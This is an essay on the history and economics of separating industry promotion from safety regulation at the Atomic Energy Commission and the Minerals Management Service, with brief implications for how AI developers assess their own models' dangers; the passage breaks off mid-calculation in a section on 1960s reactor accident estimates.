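# Separating promotion from regulation: the Atomic Energy Commission, the Minerals Management Service, and what they imply for AI companies

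## What does it mean to separate promotion from regulation?

The United States has twice broken up a federal energy agency that both promoted an industry and policed its safety. The first was the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), a five-member body that Congress created in 1946 to run the government's monopoly on nuclear technology. In 1954 Congress opened the field to private companies and told the AEC both to encourage them and to protect the public from the hazards of what they built. After growing complaints that these two duties conflicted, Congress abolished the agency. President Gerald Ford signed the law on October 11, 1974, and two new agencies began work on January 19, 1975, according to *Atomic Fission* (Wellock and Boyle, 2025), a history by the official historians of the two successor agencies. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over licensing and safety. The Energy Research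 and Development Administration (ERDA) took over nearly everything else, including weapons, and became part of the new Department of Energy (DOE) in October 1977.

The Minerals Management Service (MMS), a bureau of the Interior Department, leased seabed to energy companies, regulated their drilling and collected the royalties. By 2010 it was bringing in about $13 billion a year, according to the Interior Department's *Salazar Divides MMS's Three Conflicting Missions* (2010). On April 20 of that year an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon rig in the Gulf of Mexico killed 11 workers and began what the Congressional Research Service's *Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill* (2010) calls the largest oil spill in US waters. Twenty-nine days later the Interior Secretary, Ken Salazar, ordered the bureau divided, saying its missions conflicted. Leasing went to the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management (BOEM), safety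 to the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE), and revenue collection to the Office of Natural Resources Revenue (ONRR). In July 2026 a later secretary, Doug Burgum, recombined the leasing and safety bureaus as the Marine Minerals Administration (MMA).

Companies that build AI models also judge how dangerous those models are, and one might want to take the second job away from them. The separations at the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 and the Minerals Management Service in 2010 look like precedents. How well they apply to AI companies depends partly on what "separation" meant in each case, because it meant different things.

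### The terms

A *promotional role* is an agency's duty to develop, encourage or earn revenue from an industry. In January 1955, for example, the AEC announced a program to get private reactors built. It offered to do research for the companies in its own laboratories, pay for some of the companies' own research, and waive the charges on government-owned fuel for seven years (Walker and Wellock, 2010, *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009*). Earning revenue counts as promotional because officials responsible for billions of dollars in royalties have a reason to want production.

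A *regulatory role* is the duty to set safety rules, issue licenses, inspect, and punish violations. The AEC, for example, licensed a power reactor in two steps. It issued a construction permit if it accepted the utility's safety analysis, and an operating license once the utility had finished the plant and the AEC found that the plant met the requirements.

An agency with both roles has a *dual mandate*. The AEC had one from 1954, when, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *History* page, Congress gave it the jobs of encouraging nuclear power and regulating its safety. "Dual" is a slight simplification. The AEC also made weapons, and Salazar counted three missions at MMS because he saw leasing and revenue collection as conflicting with each other as well as with safety. Under the definition used here, leasing and revenue collection are both promotional.

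A *conflict of interest* exists when someone who has to judge a question also has a stake in the answer. In June 1956 the AEC's chairman, Lewis Strauss, was defending his budget before a House committee whose chairman doubted that industry was making any progress. Strauss replied that a group of utilities would break ground for a new reactor on August 8 and that he intended to attend the ceremony. The AEC was still deciding whether to grant that reactor a construction permit. Its decision might still have been sound, since a conflict of interest comes from someone's position and can exist without any bad judgment.

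*Regulatory capture* occurs when a regulator comes to serve the industry it regulates instead of the public. A small case is a drilling inspector who stops writing up faulty valves because the operators are old friends or because he hopes to work for them. Capture and a dual mandate can each occur without the other, though people often confuse them. Companies can capture an agency whose only duty is safety. Even without pressure from companies, an agency with a dual mandate can give safety too little weight because its statute requires its staff to get plants built.

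*Structural separation*, finally, places the two roles in different bodies with different heads, staff and budgets. The 1974 law is the standard example. The AEC's regulatory division previously had 1,400 of the agency's 7,439 staff and an operating budget of $54.4 million, according to the Senate Committee on Government Operations' report *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974* (1974). The committee expected the new commission to start with 1,923 people and $125.4 million, with the largest increases in reactor safety and safety research.

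### Three degrees of separation

The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards was a panel of outside experts that reviewed reactor applications for the AEC. Its letter of December 1960, *Regulation and Safety of Nuclear Reactors*, advised separating promotion from regulation "at the highest level practicable". To see how high a separation goes, one can look for the lowest official who still has authority over both roles.

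In the mildest arrangement, the two roles are in **separate offices under one head**. The advisers preferred this for the time being in 1960, though they mentioned two separate agencies as a possibility. They wanted one commissioner to make safety his special concern, and they wanted the staff who reviewed, inspected and licensed reactors to work entirely apart from the staff who developed them. By the following spring the AEC had appointed a Director of Regulation who reported straight to the commissioners. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Joint Committee's Staff Study on Improving the AEC Regulatory Process* (1961), from April of that year, explains why the panel did not go as far as recommending a separate agency. The people and data needed to judge a reactor were inside the AEC and its contractors, and a regulator in the same agency could get at them most easily. Walker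 and Wellock recount that a few years earlier, in a related objection, congressional staff had doubted that a purely regulatory agency could recruit enough qualified people.

Under this arrangement, the same five commissioners still decided both what to subsidize and what to license. The Senate Committee on Government Operations observed in 1974 that their development work used many times more money, staff and facilities than their regulatory work, which was why they needed a director to manage day-to-day regulation.

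BOEM and BSEE were separate agencies within the Interior Department, each with its own director. According to BOEM's account of the reorganization, the split was supposed to give permitting engineers and inspectors more independence and more control of their budget. But the department's *Establishment of the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management* (2011), the order that set up the two agencies, placed both directors under the same official, the Assistant Secretary for Land and Minerals Management. The revenue office answered to a different assistant secretary, so Salazar separated revenue collection from safety more fully than he separated leasing from safety. He did not yet separate leasing from safety for offshore wind, where BSEE would take over inspection and enforcement only once the assistant secretary judged that there was enough activity to justify the transfer.

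The July 2026 reunification moved the lowest common superior back down from an assistant secretary to a single bureau director. The Interior Department's order, *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration*, instructs that director to set up clear internal lines of authority for safety enforcement, roughly the arrangement the AEC adopted in 1961.

The NRC is **a separate commission outside any department**. The *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974* gave it five members, whom the president appoints with the Senate's consent and who decide by majority vote. When the Department of Energy absorbed ERDA in 1977, the NRC stayed outside it, so the Secretary of Energy took over promotion but gained no authority over the regulator. The president is the only official above both the secretary and the commissioners, and the 1974 act limited the president's power over the commissioners.

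### Independent of whom?

The word "independent" is more ambiguous than "separate". In 1974 Congress applied it to both of the AEC's successors, calling ERDA an "independent executive agency" and the NRC an "independent regulatory commission". For ERDA this meant only that it belonged to no department. The president appointed its single Administrator, and the act set no conditions on removing him. Salazar's department likewise described its three new offices as independent, though all of them reported to Salazar through assistant secretaries. From here on, every use of "independence" specifies whom the regulator is independent from, and there are three possibilities.

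Independence from *industry* is the ability to decide without direction from the regulated companies. The 1974 act protected it by forbidding NRC commissioners to hold any other job or run any business while in office, but that rule did not cover jobs they took afterwards. In August 2026, Patteson (2026) reported in *Trump's head of offshore leasing leaving for Halliburton* that Matt Giacona, the acting director of the newly reunited MMA, would leave at the start of September for Halliburton, an oilfield services firm. The move alone is not evidence that he favored anyone while in government. It does illustrate a tie to industry that reorganizing agencies does not remove, since the head of a bureau with only safety duties could take the same job.

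A regulator's independence from the promoting agency depends partly on who directs it and partly on where it gets its information. The Senate Committee on Government Operations thought the separation would be incomplete unless the new regulator had its own research staff. Under the administration's original bill, it would have relied on ERDA's staff or outside contractors. The final act created a research office inside the NRC but gave the national laboratories to ERDA, so it also required ERDA to do paid research for the NRC on request and give NRC staff access to its facilities. The NRC therefore had its own chain of command from the start but still depended on the promoter's laboratories for some of its information. Congress also gave the NRC licensing authority over some of ERDA's own projects, including storage facilities for high-level radioactive waste and demonstration reactors that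 supplied power to the grid.

When people call the NRC an independent agency, they usually mean that it is independent of the *president*. Under the act as Congress wrote it in 1974, commissioners served five-year terms that ended in different years, no more than three could belong to one party, and the president could remove a member for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". The president had more control over the chairmanship, and could choose which commissioner held it and change that choice at will. The orders that created BSEE included no such protections. Its director was fairly independent of the leasing bureau but had no independence from the administration, so a president who wanted more drilling could press both bureaus for it through the same chain of command.

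### From 1946 to 2026

- **1946:** Congress creates the AEC, which takes charge of the nuclear program in 1947.
- **1954:** A new Atomic Energy Act permits private nuclear power and gives the AEC its dual mandate.
- **1961:** The AEC has a Director of Regulation, separate from its development staff but under the same commissioners.
- **October 11, 1974:** President Ford signs the act that abolishes the AEC.
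- **January 19, 1975:** The NRC and ERDA begin work.
- **October 1, 1977:** ERDA merges into the Department of Energy.
- **January 19, 1982:** Interior Secretary James Watt creates MMS by order.
- **April 20, 2010:** The Deepwater Horizon rig explodes.
- **May 19, 2010:** Salazar orders the division of MMS. In June the bureau takes a temporary name, the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management, Regulation and Enforcement.
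- **October 1, 2010:** Revenue collection moves to ONRR.
- **October 1, 2011:** The temporary bureau splits into BOEM and BSEE.
- **July 10, 2026:** Burgum's order reunites BOEM and BSEE as the MMA and leaves ONRR apart.

The functions themselves passed down as follows.

| Function | Original agency | Body after the split | Body in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing and inspecting civilian reactors and nuclear materials | AEC | NRC | NRC |
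| Research to check the safety of licensed reactors | AEC | NRC | NRC |
| Developing nuclear and other energy technology | AEC, with parts of other agencies | ERDA | DOE |
| Nuclear weapons work | AEC | ERDA | DOE |
| Offshore leasing, resource evaluation and environmental review | MMS | BOEM | MMA |
| Offshore drilling permits, inspection, penalties and spill response | MMS | BSEE | MMA |
| Royalties and other revenue, onshore and offshore | MMS | ONRR | ONRR |

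The offshore rows do not divide cleanly into promotion and regulation. BOEM leased the seabed, but it also studied how drilling there would affect the environment, which most people would call a protective task. Its planners moved the environmental reviewers out of the regional leasing offices but kept them in the same bureau, so there was also a smaller separation, of the mildest kind, within the larger one.

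### What the splits left with the companies

The table lists only government functions, because neither breakup changed what the companies did. A utility that wanted a reactor in 1956 chose the site and the design, and wrote the analysis arguing that the plant would be safe. AEC staff reviewed the application, the advisory panel reviewed it again, and the commissioners decided. The 1974 act transferred the government's part of this procedure to the NRC but left the applicant's part in place. It did add a duty for companies, requiring directors and responsible officers of nuclear firms to notify the commission immediately if they learned of a defect that could create a substantial safety hazard.

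In engineering, a *safety case* is a builder's written argument that its product is safe enough. Offshore operators also write much of their own safety case. They draw up the plans for exploration and spill response, and they run the safety management systems that federal rules require. The government's job is to approve, inspect and penalize.

The one exception to the separation was that the government still judged the safety of most of the nuclear facilities it ran. The AEC had its own reactors, and in 1961 the advisory panel said that these should protect the public as well as licensed reactors did, and that the new Director of Regulation's role in this was unclear. The 1974 act put a short list of ERDA's facilities under NRC licensing and left ERDA responsible for the safe operation of the rest.

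A company that develops AI models, like the utility, builds the product and writes the case for its safety. It may also decide whether that case is good enough, as the AEC's reviewers did. Many developers have published *capability thresholds*, levels of dangerous ability at which they have said they will require stronger safeguards or a halt. If the developer itself decides whether a model has reached a threshold, the author and the reviewer work for the same firm. Congress in 1974 and Salazar in 2010 were moving the power of review from one public body to another. For an AI company, somebody would first have to move that power out of the firm or separate it from the rest of the firm.

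## Why might an agency with both jobs neglect safety?

The case for breaking up an agency depends on how promoting an industry changes the safety work its staff do, because a conflict of interest does not by itself produce bad decisions. Several economists and legal scholars have suggested that officials with both jobs can care about safety as much as anyone and still do too little about it.

### Countable and uncountable work

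An agency can list the leases it sold and the reactors it licensed, but not the accidents it prevented, and a year without an accident may reflect good inspection or luck. In the law review article *Too Many Things to Do*, Biber (2009) argued that a federal agency with several goals will systematically do too little about a goal that is hard to measure when it competes with one that is easy to measure. This can happen without capture by industry, and even when officials want exactly what Congress wants. One of his examples, taken from the political scientist James Q. Wilson, is the FBI's long concentration on bank robberies and kidnappings, which were easier to investigate and prosecute than drug distribution and organized crime and carried less risk of a corruption scandal.

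Biber applied a theory that economists had developed for private firms. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) asked how an employer should pay someone who has several tasks when only some of the results can be measured. For instance, if a school pays teachers for their pupils' scores on a basic-skills test, the teachers may spend less time encouraging curiosity and creative thinking.

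A stripped-down version with two tasks shows how the theory applies to a dual mandate. Suppose an agency puts effort *p* into getting permits issued and effort *s* into safety. The total cost of its effort is

½(*p*² + *s*² + 2*gps*)

where *g* measures how much work on one task raises the cost of work on the other. The agency earns a reward of *a* for each unit of effort on permits and *b* for each unit on safety. These rewards need not be money, and for an agency they are more likely to be larger budgets, promotions or a friendly hearing in Congress. The agency adds effort to each task until one more unit would cost as much as it earns, which gives two equations:

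*p* + *gs* = *a*

*s* + *gp* = *b*

Solving them for safety gives

*s* = (*b* − *ga*)/(1 − *g*²)

When the tasks compete, *g* is positive, and the reward for permits, *a*, enters the formula with a minus sign. Raising *a* therefore lowers *s*, even if the reward for safety stays the same. The table uses *g* = 0.5 and *b* = 1, and all the numbers are illustrative.

| Agency | Reward for permits (*a*) | Effort on permits (*p*) | Effort on safety (*s*) |
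|---|---|---|---|
| Both jobs | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Both jobs | 1.5 | 1.33 | 0.33 |
| Both jobs | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Safety only | none | 0 | 1 |

When the reward for permits rises from 1 to 1.5, safety effort falls by half, even though nobody has decided that safety matters less. An agency that issues no permits sets its safety effort *s* equal to *b*, which is 1.

Congress could also protect safety by pressing less hard for permits. If it cut *a* from 1.5 to 0.75, the combined agency would raise its safety effort to 0.83, but its effort on permits would drop from 1.33 to 0.33. Holmstrom and Milgrom showed that when an employer cannot measure one task at all, it can use pay to encourage that task only by weakening the reward for the other. They used this to explain why homeowners seldom write penalties for lateness into remodeling contracts. A homeowner can measure how late the work is but not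 how carefully it is done, and a contractor hurrying to avoid a penalty will take less care.

Splitting the work between two agencies avoids this sacrifice. If *a* is 1.5, a separate promotional agency would put 1.5 into permits and the safety agency would put 1 into safety. Both tasks would get more effort than under a single agency, but the government would have to pay a second staff. Holmstrom and Milgrom similarly found that an employer with two workers should give one the easily measured tasks and the other the rest, so that it can reward the first worker strongly without drawing effort away from the other tasks.

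The example makes the actual breakups look better than they were in one respect, because the NRC and BSEE both took over permits along with safety. Officials can count permits, and companies complain when they are slow, so a regulator with no promotional role may still be under pressure to hurry. Biber describes the same tension at the Food and Drug Administration, which has to keep unsafe drugs off the market and also review new ones promptly. Separation probably lowers *a* at such an agency, but not to zero.

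### Careers, budgets and unwelcome data

Civil servants seldom earn bonuses, so they work largely for reputation. Tirole (1993), in *The Internal Organization of Government*, analyzed how this affects an official with two tasks. Suppose that officials of low ability do poorly at both tasks however hard they try, while able ones can do well at a task by concentrating on it. One clear success is then enough to prove ability, so an able official does best to put all their effort into the task that future employers look at. Employers, in turn, learn most from the task that officials are trying hard at, since a poor result on a neglected task is weak evidence about anyone's talent. An agency that has settled on one mission therefore tends to stay with it. Tirole's example is a defense program officer whose superiors judge him by whether his programs start and keep going, and who therefore has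 little reason to watch their cost. Officials would divide their effort, however, if they could prove their ability only by succeeding at both tasks.

An ambitious engineer at the AEC presumably had more posts to aim for in development, which was by far the larger side of the agency. Biber's main case, the US Forest Service, shows in more detail how budgets and careers can follow the larger mission. Congress originally told the Service to manage the national forests for timber and water. In 1960 and 1976 it added other goals, including recreation and wildlife diversity. But the Service kept increasing timber production through the late 1970s and the 1980s. It drew a significant part of its budget from timber sales and used timber quotas to evaluate its field staff. In the 1950s, more than 90% of its professional employees had been foresters, whose profession then regarded growing timber as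 its central purpose. Attitudes inside the Service had changed by the 1990s, partly because it had begun to hire people from other backgrounds.

The Service was also slow to collect information that might have counted against logging. In the 1970s biologists began to worry that cutting old-growth forest in the Pacific Northwest was harming the spotted owl and other species, but the Service took a long time to compile data on those species. Wildlife surveys are expensive, and an agency organized around timber has little to gain from one that might require it to cut less. Biber does not accuse anyone of bad faith.

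Withholding bad news the agency already has is more serious. Tirole starts from the fact that officials usually know more than the politicians who supervise them, so they can choose what to pass on. He was concerned with companies and other interest groups that press an official to release only the information that favors them. An agency's own program can create the same temptation. If a safety engineer finds a flaw in a design the agency has spent years promoting, the flaw embarrasses the people who would have to announce it.

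The Forest Service is only one agency, and Biber admits that its history has other explanations. Members of Congress and presidential appointees pressed it to "get the cut out", and many members of the committees that controlled its budget came from timber states. That pressure might have led the agency to cut a great deal of timber even without any internal distortion.

### One head, one decision

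When promoters and safety staff work in the same agency, their disagreements go to a head who is responsible for the program's schedule as well as its safety. If the head overrules a safety objection, outsiders may see only the decision. When the safety staff belong to another agency, its head can refuse approval, and the promoter has to persuade that agency or appeal to the president, Congress or a court. More people then learn of the dispute, including some with no stake in the program.

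A single head may also find it hard to stop a project that is well under way. Tirole describes a version of this problem in which a public enterprise overruns its budget. Suppose, for illustration, that the enterprise has spent 8 on a project that needs another 6 and will be worth 10. A government that weighs all the costs and benefits will finish the project, because 10 is more than 6, even though it would not have started had it known the total would be 14. The enterprise can foresee this, so it has less reason to control its costs. Tirole's remedy is to let a finance ministry decide once costs run over, because it cares mainly about the budget and will more often refuse to continue.

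Tirole was writing about money, but the AEC's two-step licensing of reactors had the same structure. An agency that had helped pay for a reactor and wanted it as a demonstration would have found it awkward to refuse an operating license once the plant was built, and the utility would have known that. A regulator with no stake in the project can more credibly threaten to refuse a license.

The remedy works only if the second body makes its own decisions. Tirole notes in a footnote that a prime minister who routinely took over the ministers' decisions would recreate the single decision-maker. The same objection applies to any separation in which one official has authority over both agencies and uses it.

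### When a split does not help

The two-task model can also show when separation fails to improve safety. Suppose that after a split only a fraction *k* of the safety agency's effort does any good, because its reviewers no longer hear what the development engineers know. The agency puts in 1 unit of effort but accomplishes only *k*. The combined agency accomplished 0.33 when the reward for permits was 1.5, so separation improves safety only if *k* is greater than 0.33. The combined agency accomplished 0.67 when the reward was 1, so *k* would have to be greater than 0.67. A split can therefore lose more information and still improve safety when the pressure to promote is stronger.

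This calculation assumes that the safety agency gets credit for all its effort. If it gets credit only for useful effort, it will also try less hard. Its effort then falls to *k* and its accomplishment to *k*², which raises the threshold in the 1.5 case from 0.33 to about 0.58.

A separate agency is also weak if politicians place little value on safety. If the reward for safety, *b*, is 0.3, a safety-only agency puts 0.3 units of effort into safety, slightly less than the combined agency did when safety earned 1 and permits 1.5. The combined agency would have done no safety work at the lower reward, so the split still helps, but the public gets very little protection. Biber considers the possibility that Congress is content with the neglect, in which case the agency is only following instructions. He answers that Congress has often been dissatisfied and tried to correct its agencies. That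 is true of some goals at some times, and a breakup that follows a disaster may come when *b* is unusually high.

Much of the evidence that Holmstrom and Milgrom cite for their model comes from business. Electronics companies, for example, tended to employ their own sales staff in districts where they found individual sales hard to measure, and to use independent representatives elsewhere. The model may fit government less well, since Biber concedes that legislators cannot adjust an agency's rewards the way a firm adjusts sales commissions. Civil service rules limit what legislators can do to individual employees, and hearings and budget fights take up legislators' time. The direction of the effect seems more trustworthy than any estimate of its size, because it requires only that an agency gets more credit for one kind of work and cannot do everything.

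### Separated regulators and paid advocates

The theories so far assume honest officials. Other theorists assume that a company can corrupt officials, and ask whether two regulators are harder to corrupt than one. Laffont and Martimort (1999), in *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior*, concluded that dividing tasks and information among several self-interested regulators can protect against capture, because each has less discretion to use in the company's favor. A regulator who sees only part of a company's affairs also doesn't know how much a favor is worth to the company, which makes a corrupt bargain harder to reach.

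*The Public Management of Risk* (Hiriart, Martimort and Pouyet, 2010) applied the idea to accidents. In its model, a company can take costly precautions or secretly skip them. One monitor may inspect before any accident, and another may investigate after one. If the same official does both jobs, the company can spread its bribes over the two occasions. Smaller bribes are easier to hide, because the difficulty of hiding a payment rises faster than its size. If the difficulty rises with the square of the payment, hiding one bribe of 2 is twice as hard as hiding two bribes of 1. With separate monitors, the inspector also has to fear that the investigator will expose the deal. Hiriart and colleagues found that separation makes capture harder and makes it worthwhile to investigate more often. They were therefore doubtful about the Department of Energy's merger of an office that supported safety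 at its nuclear sites with an office that oversaw it.

Other models are less favorable to separation. Hiriart and colleagues mention earlier work by Shleifer and Vishny, in which several officials who control the same firm each demand a bribe and the total becomes excessive. Martimort (1999), in *Renegotiation design with multiple regulators*, found that two regulators can reduce a company's excess profits more than one can, but also make production less efficient. Hemsley (2016), in *Corruption and optimal regulation under common agency*, concluded that separating self-interested regulators is best when the projects they regulate are large, as reactors and offshore platforms presumably are. There is also some evidence from investors, who treated the division of the US maritime agency in two as bad news for shipping companies, according to Marín Uribe and Sicotte in *Does the Separation of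 Regulatory Powers Reduce the Threat of Capture?*

These theories concern two officials who both police the same company, so they do not quite describe the breakup of an agency with a dual mandate. Separating the AEC's promotional and regulatory jobs still left a reactor operator with one federal safety regulator, and therefore one agency to capture.

A theory of advocates is more relevant, because it concerns officials who argue for opposite sides. Tirole outlined it in 1993 from joint work with Mathias Dewatripont, and its best-known version is their 1999 paper, *Advocates*. In the theory, a government must choose between policy A, policy B and leaving things alone. Evidence may exist for A, for B, for both or for neither, and looking for either kind takes work. The government adopts a policy if it has evidence for that policy only. If it has evidence for both or neither, it leaves things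 alone.

Suppose the government employs one investigator and can base the reward only on the final decision. An investigator who finds evidence on both sides produces the same decision as one who doesn't search, and so must receive the same pay. If the investigator is paid only when policy changes, one who has found evidence for A has no reason to look for evidence for B, which could only cancel the first discovery. The government does better to hire an advocate for each policy and pay each one for winning. If each search succeeds half the time, an advocate who searches will win one time in four, by finding evidence when the opponent does not, so searching is worthwhile if the prize is at least four times its cost.

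An agency that has to make the case both for and against a reactor resembles the lone investigator. Giving the two cases to two agencies should produce more evidence about both, but an advocate has reason to hide whatever helps the other side. Tirole also assumes that somebody then makes the best decision on the evidence presented, which he calls a strong assumption. It is particularly difficult to apply to nuclear licensing, because the NRC makes the licensing decision itself rather than arguing for safety before a neutral judge.

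### The case for keeping the jobs together

In the two-task model, a negative *g* means that work on one task makes the other easier. With *g* = −0.5 and both rewards at 1, the combined agency puts 2 units of effort into safety and a safety-only agency puts in 1, so splitting the combined agency would halve safety effort. This is a formal version of the AEC advisers' 1961 argument for keeping regulation inside the agency. An engineer who has designed cooling systems, for example, is likely to be better at finding faults in one.

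In real agencies, promotion and safety probably compete for money and the agency head's attention, but also share technical knowledge. Holmstrom and Milgrom warn that their model exaggerates how freely an employer can split tasks into separate jobs, since some tasks, such as producing goods quickly and producing them well, "cannot always be separated".

Biber, who cites the AEC among his examples, accepts that a new agency with one clear mission can attract committed staff and develop expertise in work that its parent neglected. But he expects splitting agencies to help only in limited circumstances, because many goals depend on one another. He argues that it would be silly to have separate agencies for logging, mining, grazing and recreation on the same piece of land. Each agency's decisions would affect the others, so they would need constant coordination. If Congress created another body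 to settle their disputes, that body would have the same conflicting goals.

An agency that gets blamed for accidents but gets no credit for energy has much less reason than an agency with both jobs to ask whether a small gain in safety is worth a large delay. After a split, that trade-off may fall to a president or a congressional committee with less technical knowledge than the old agency had. Whether this is a loss depends on how badly the old agency made that trade-off.

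*Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance* reports that staff are less sure how their work serves an agency's goals when the agency must both support and restrain the same parties. Separating the two jobs within the agency is a possible compromise, but the paper warns that this can lead to neglected goals or coordination failures.

Biber suggests several ways to correct a multiple-goal agency without dismantling it. Congress can take back particular decisions, as it did in 1964 when it reserved the power to designate wilderness areas, but it has time for only a few of these. It can require an agency to study the goal it tends to ignore. Since 1970 federal agencies have had to write environmental impact statements before major actions that significantly affect the environment, and by 2002 they were producing about 500 a year. Congress can also give a second agency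 the power to comment on the first agency's plans or to block them. The US Fish and Wildlife Service comes close to having the power to block another agency's project when it threatens an endangered species, and private citizens can go to court to enforce the law. Biber thinks a power to block is more likely than a power to comment to secure a minimum level of protection, but that litigation can use up much of the benefit.

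## Why was the Atomic Energy Commission split in 1974?

Members of Congress first called for splitting the AEC in 1956, eighteen years before Congress did it. During those years the agency lost the trust of many people outside the nuclear industry because of how it handled several safety disputes. Those disputes help explain why Congress wanted to take regulation away from an agency that also promoted nuclear power, but they explain less about the timing, because in 1974 Congress was mainly trying to deal with an energy shortage.

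### One commission with two duties

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 gave the AEC its dual mandate. It let private companies own reactors under license and made the growth of a private nuclear industry one of the agency's main goals. In *Containing the Atom*, an NRC-sponsored history, Walker (1992) notes that the AEC devoted much less of its attention and resources to regulation than to weapons and promotion.

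The AEC's overseers in Congress had similar priorities. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, with nine members from each chamber, was the only committee that supervised the agency, and the rest of Congress usually accepted its advice. Its members cared about safety, but they also wanted commercial reactors soon and often complained that the AEC was too slow, which in the two-task model amounts to a large reward for promotion.

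### The Fermi reactor

The Enrico Fermi plant was the reactor whose groundbreaking Lewis Strauss promised in June 1956 to attend. A group of companies led by the president of Detroit Edison wanted to build it on the shore of Lake Erie, about 30 miles from both Detroit and Toledo. It was a fast breeder, a reactor that converts the common form of uranium into plutonium and can make at least as much fuel as it uses. Liquid sodium, which can burn or explode on contact with air or water, would cool it. In November 1955, part of the core of the AEC's small experimental breeder in Idaho had melted during a test that went wrong in about two seconds.

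On June 6, 1956, the AEC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards reported that it had too little information to be sure the Detroit project's reactor could run at its planned site without endangering the public (Mazuzan and Walker, *Controlling the Atom*, 1984). The committee doubted that experiments could settle the question before the planned opening unless the AEC expanded its own breeder research. Some members wanted a prototype to operate at a remote site first.

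The AEC did not publish the letter. The day after Strauss talked about the groundbreaking, another commissioner, Thomas Murray, read the panel's conclusions to the same House subcommittee. He was arguing for research money that the subcommittee had cut, but he also revealed an unfavorable safety report on a pending application. He then told Senator Clinton Anderson, the chairman of the Joint Committee, about the report. When Anderson asked for the whole letter, the AEC sent it but asked him to keep it confidential, and his committee sent it back. AEC officials argued that their advisers would be less independent if their advice on pending cases became public. They also refused to give the letter to the governor of Michigan.

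The AEC's licensing staff recommended a construction permit on the condition that the company solve the safety problems before operating the reactor. The staff thought the company could solve them in time and that the containment building would hold the worst credible accident. When the commissioners met on August 1, Harold Vance, who favored the permit, said that the AEC would not ordinarily issue one until an applicant had met reasonable safety requirements, but that waiting might delay "a very important program". The commissioners voted three to one for the permit, with Murray against, and the majority decided not to mention the split in the press release. The AEC issued the permit on August 4, four days before the groundbreaking.

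Vance's remark is unusually direct evidence that the AEC's promotional role affected a safety decision. The decision was more defensible than its critics allowed. The company still needed a second license to operate the reactor, and the chairman of the expert panel told his colleagues he did not think the AEC had gone against the panel's advice. In 1961 the Supreme Court upheld the permit. Some of the critics also had other grievances. Anderson had a long-running feud with Strauss, and Democrats on the Joint Committee had just lost a vote on a bill for government-built reactors. The three labor unions that petitioned against the permit also favored public power.

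The secrecy was harder to defend. Anderson accused the AEC of "star chamber" proceedings and said he would ask Congress to consider dividing it into a promotional agency and a regulatory one. Representative Chet Holifield, a California Democrat on the Joint Committee, promised to sponsor a bill to do so.

### Reform inside the agency

In 1957 Congress settled for more openness, requiring the AEC to publish the expert panel's report on every power reactor and to hold a public hearing before licensing one. The Joint Committee's staff studied creating a separate regulatory agency but found the arguments against it strong at that stage of the industry's development.

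Meanwhile, in December 1957, the AEC put licensing into a new division under Harold Price, a lawyer who had run the division's predecessor. Price still reported to the general manager, who also directed the development programs. Commissioner Loren Olson later proposed a separate Director of Regulation. The general manager had thirteen officers reporting to him, and Olson thought it wrong in principle for someone with promotional duties to supervise regulators. The commissioners also worried that Congress might impose a more drastic change if they did nothing. The general manager, A. R. Luedecke, objected that the plan was premature, would duplicate support staff and would leave the commissioners to coordinate the two sides themselves. The commissioners nevertheless created the post in early 1961 and appointed Price to it.

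Price could now take a safety question to the commissioners without going through the head of development. But the commissioners were still responsible for both promotion and regulation, and the development staff still controlled nearly all safety research. The regulators had no research program of their own, so if they needed an experiment, they had to ask the promotional side of the agency to pay for and manage it.

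In a 1961 study for the University of Michigan Law School, former AEC lawyers William Berman and Lee Hydeman concluded that regulation needed a separate agency. Asked about the study at a press conference, President Kennedy said he thought promotion and regulation were already in fair balance. The Joint Committee consulted industrial leaders and law professors, and few of the 33 who replied wanted a separate agency. The committee's staff preferred to have a board of experts within the AEC decide licensing cases, and the agency set up licensing boards in 1962.

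AEC officials accepted that a separate regulator might be appropriate someday, but they usually said that day was five or ten years away. In 1970 Price and Glenn Seaborg, then the chairman, said the agency had been saying this since 1955. At hearings in 1967, AEC and industry officials argued that people still had too little experience with reactors to cut the regulators off from research and development. In 1968 Representative John Anderson of Illinois, a member of the Joint Committee, told a group of nuclear professionals that it was unrealistic to put the question off for another five or ten years. He thought a separate agency could get the technical information it needed without undue hardship.

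In October 1968 the AEC's general counsel, Joseph Hennessey, advised the commissioners on whether a new agency should take over regulation. He expected such an agency to judge reactor safety as objectively as possible. But he thought this advantage was outweighed by the risk that it would burden the AEC's development programs, duplicate administrative work and make informal consultation harder. He was therefore treating difficulties for the AEC's promotional work as a reason to keep a less objective regulator, which a lawyer for a purely regulatory agency would have had less reason to do. In 1969 the commissioners created a panel to hear some licensing appeals for them, so that they would less often have to judge projects they were promoting. Industry representatives complained that the panel would add another delay.

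### The accident study of 1964–65

In 1957 WASH-740, a report by the AEC's Brookhaven National Laboratory, estimated that a reactor accident could, in the worst case, kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion in property damage. The report helped make the case for the Price-Anderson Act, passed that year, which committed the government to covering part of the damages from a nuclear accident. The law was due to expire in August 1967. At a hearing in 1964 Holifield asked, almost in passing, whether the AEC would update the report before seeking an extension, and Commissioner James Ramey said it would.

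As Walker describes, the Brookhaven team again assumed that the core melted, the safety systems failed and a large hole opened in the containment building. Reactors had grown several times larger since 1957 and contained more radioactive material. After one early estimate of 45,000 deaths, the team decided to leave out casualties because the numbers were so uncertain and likely to alarm people. The team estimated that the damage could reach $17 billion and that 10,000 to 100,000 square kilometers would be contaminated.

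These figures describe an accident that everyone involved considered very unlikely, but nobody could say how unlikely. The Brookhaven scientists refused to guess. A consulting firm, the Planning Research Corporation, looked at 1,500 reactor-years of operation and reported with 95% confidence that the chance of a catastrophe was no more than 1 in 500 per reactor per year. The limit can be checked with a short calculation. If the chance were exactly 1 in 500, the probability of getting through 1,500 reactor-years without a catastrophe would be

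(1 − 1/500)¹⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

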